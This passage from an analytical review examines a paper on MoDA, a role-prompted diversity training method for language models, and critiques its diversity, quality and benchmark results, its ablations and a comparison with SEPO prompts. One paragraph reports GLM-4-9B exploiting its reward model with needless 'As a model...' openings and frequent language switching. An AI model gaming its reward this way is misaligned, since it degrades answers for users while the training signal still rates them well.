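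With reasoning on, the results look more like a failure than a success. An average distance of 0.909 means that ten answers to one prompt were about as unlike one another as Jiang and colleagues' random pairs, most of which answered different prompts. The distances may not be directly comparable, because the encoders may differ, but utility also fell, from 4.90 to 3.39. If all ten answers were different, utility would be close to their average quality, which would then be only about 3.4 out of 10. The paper nevertheless presents this model as better than the baselines in both diversity and quality. The quality it reports for Infinite-Chat is accuracy on general benchmarks without a role, which doesn't measure the quality of answers to the open-ended prompts.

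The results for scientific ideas are mixed. With reasoning off, embedding distance rose from 0.144 to 0.547 when the model proposed hypotheses to explain data, but a language-model judge's average rating fell from 4.03 to 3.80 out of 5. When the model proposed a follow-up to earlier papers, distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96 out of 10. That quality score measures similarity to the real follow-up paper, so it partly penalises variety. The test also covered only ten research topics.

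Some published examples also look less varied on closer reading. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles named six books, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Asked for a rum cocktail, the original model gave three piña coladas and three margaritas, which are normally made with tequila. MoDA gave a mojito and five more elaborate recipes, including a "Midnight Mallard" garnished with an optional glowing feather.

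### What the capability gain measures

Without a role or reasoning, MoDA averaged 73.2% on seven general benchmarks, 10.3 points above the original model. Two multiple-choice tests account for about five sixths of the gain. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and from 48.4% to 73.4% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. With reasoning, the original model scored 64.9% and 70.9% on these tests, and MoDA's average gain across all seven benchmarks was only one point. Each model's average had a standard error of 0.7 points.

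Much of the larger gain may come from answering in a form the scoring program can read. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 16% on one four-option test and 6% on another, below the 25% expected from guessing. Another model, GLM-4-9B, rose from 22% to 85% on GSM8K's school-level arithmetic after MoDA training. These results are hard to explain by knowledge alone, but they support the narrower claim that MoDA maintained the ability to answer standard questions.

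GLM-4-9B's utility on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. The researchers blame unnecessary openings such as "As a model...", which the reward model did not penalise. Removing these raised utility to 3.30, recovering about 40% of the loss. The model also switched languages so often that the researchers had to sharply increase the penalty for doing so.

An earlier abstract of *Forty Shades of Blue* reported a 29.1% gain in embedding diversity and a 22.4% gain in capability on five benchmarks. The later version reports a 265% gain in embedding diversity on Infinite-Chat, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the training and test settings.

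### Numbers, personas and the gate removed

For the ablations, the researchers trained each variant for two passes over the data, half as long as they trained the main Qwen model. Accuracy is the average over the seven benchmarks, and distance is again measured on Infinite-Chat.

| Variant | Accuracy, no role | Accuracy, with roles | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts, no training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
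| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, no gate, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, no gate, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Six written personas | 70.1% | 66.1% | 0.194 |
| Six fruit words | 69.7% | 67.9% | 0.197 |
| One numbered role | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| Six numbered roles (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

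The gate is necessary at this weight. Without it, the model produced almost unrelated texts and answered hardly any questions correctly when given a role. A weight of 10 did as much damage. A weight of 1 avoided this damage but produced less variety than MoDA, and the researchers did not test weights between 1 and 10.

The case for six roles is much weaker. Training with "You are role 1" on every prompt produced 86% of MoDA's increase in distance over the original model. The reward apparently taught the model to vary its answers whenever it saw a role prompt, and the different numbers added little. The developers say roles sometimes learn their own habits, but they give only examples and don't measure whether a role behaves consistently across prompts.

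The written personas, such as "a rigorous mathematician" and "a patient educator", produced less variety than the numbers. A persona may change the tone of an answer more than its content, since a mathematician and an educator can both compare time to a river. In the fruit-word variant, the researchers told the model to start each answer with a word such as "APPLE", which they removed before scoring. This variant performed about as well as the personas.

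Longer training could still make the roles more distinct. After two passes, MoDA's distance was 0.257, below the 0.274 that DivPO reached after four, so MoDA's lead came entirely from the second half of training. There is no single-role run of that length. The ablation table also gives MoDA the same 73.2% accuracy as the longer run, so this figure may not come from the two-pass model, and comparing it with the other variants' accuracy may be unfair.

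### Were the baselines allowed several prompts?

The paper's main text describes adding role prompts for every method, but its appendix describes rotating through roles only for models with role conditioning. Numbered prompts made little difference to the untrained model, so they probably would not have helped the other methods much. A harder test for MoDA would give the other methods several prompts with real content instead of just numbers.

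Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *One Model, Many Modes* that such prompts can add considerable variety without any training. In their method, SEPO, a language model writes candidate system prompts, and SEPO tests how each one changes another model's responses. SEPO repeatedly picks the prompt whose effect differs most from that of the nearest prompt already chosen, as long as response quality stays above a threshold. For each user request, it then uses one of ten prompts at random. MoDA selects answers during training by much the same rule that SEPO uses to build its set of prompts.

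A language-model judge scored the results from 1 to 5, across four tasks and three small models.

| Prompts | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary prompt | 1.92 | 3.72 |
| Ten written prompts, no selection | 2.95 | 3.50 |
| Ten prompts selected by SEPO | 3.43 | 3.30 |

Prompts selected for a model with 1.7 billion parameters also worked on one with 32 billion, where diversity on open-ended prompts rose by 1.28 points and quality fell by 0.11. Nobody has compared SEPO directly with MoDA, so it is unknown how much MoDA's training adds to well-chosen prompts.

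### Who gets the extra variety?

The MoDA paper argues that variety should be optional because many questions have one right answer. Someone who asks for Albert Einstein's birthday doesn't need six different answers. DARLING and DivPO change how a model answers every prompt, whereas a MoDA user can leave out the role for factual questions and include it for stories or research ideas. Software can also collect the six answers, then rank them or combine them into one.

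The failed variants without a gate are good evidence that this switch works. In the version with a weight of 100, training mostly damaged the answers the model gave in its roles. It answered only 5.4% of questions correctly with roles but 61.6% without them, close to the original model's 62.9%.

The same separation is a drawback for users who don't know about the roles. If extreme variety appeared only with a role in the failed runs, the milder variety that MoDA teaches may also appear only with a role. Someone who types an ordinary question and presses "regenerate" could then still get much the same answer each time. The researchers never measured variety without a role, so some of it may carry over.

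A company could solve this by having its software assign a random role to each request. In the ablation, using roles lowered accuracy on the general benchmarks by only 1.6 points, so assigning them for every question might be acceptable when reasoning is off. Using roles only for open-ended requests would be safer, but the software would have to recognise those requests, and the researchers didn't test a way to do that.
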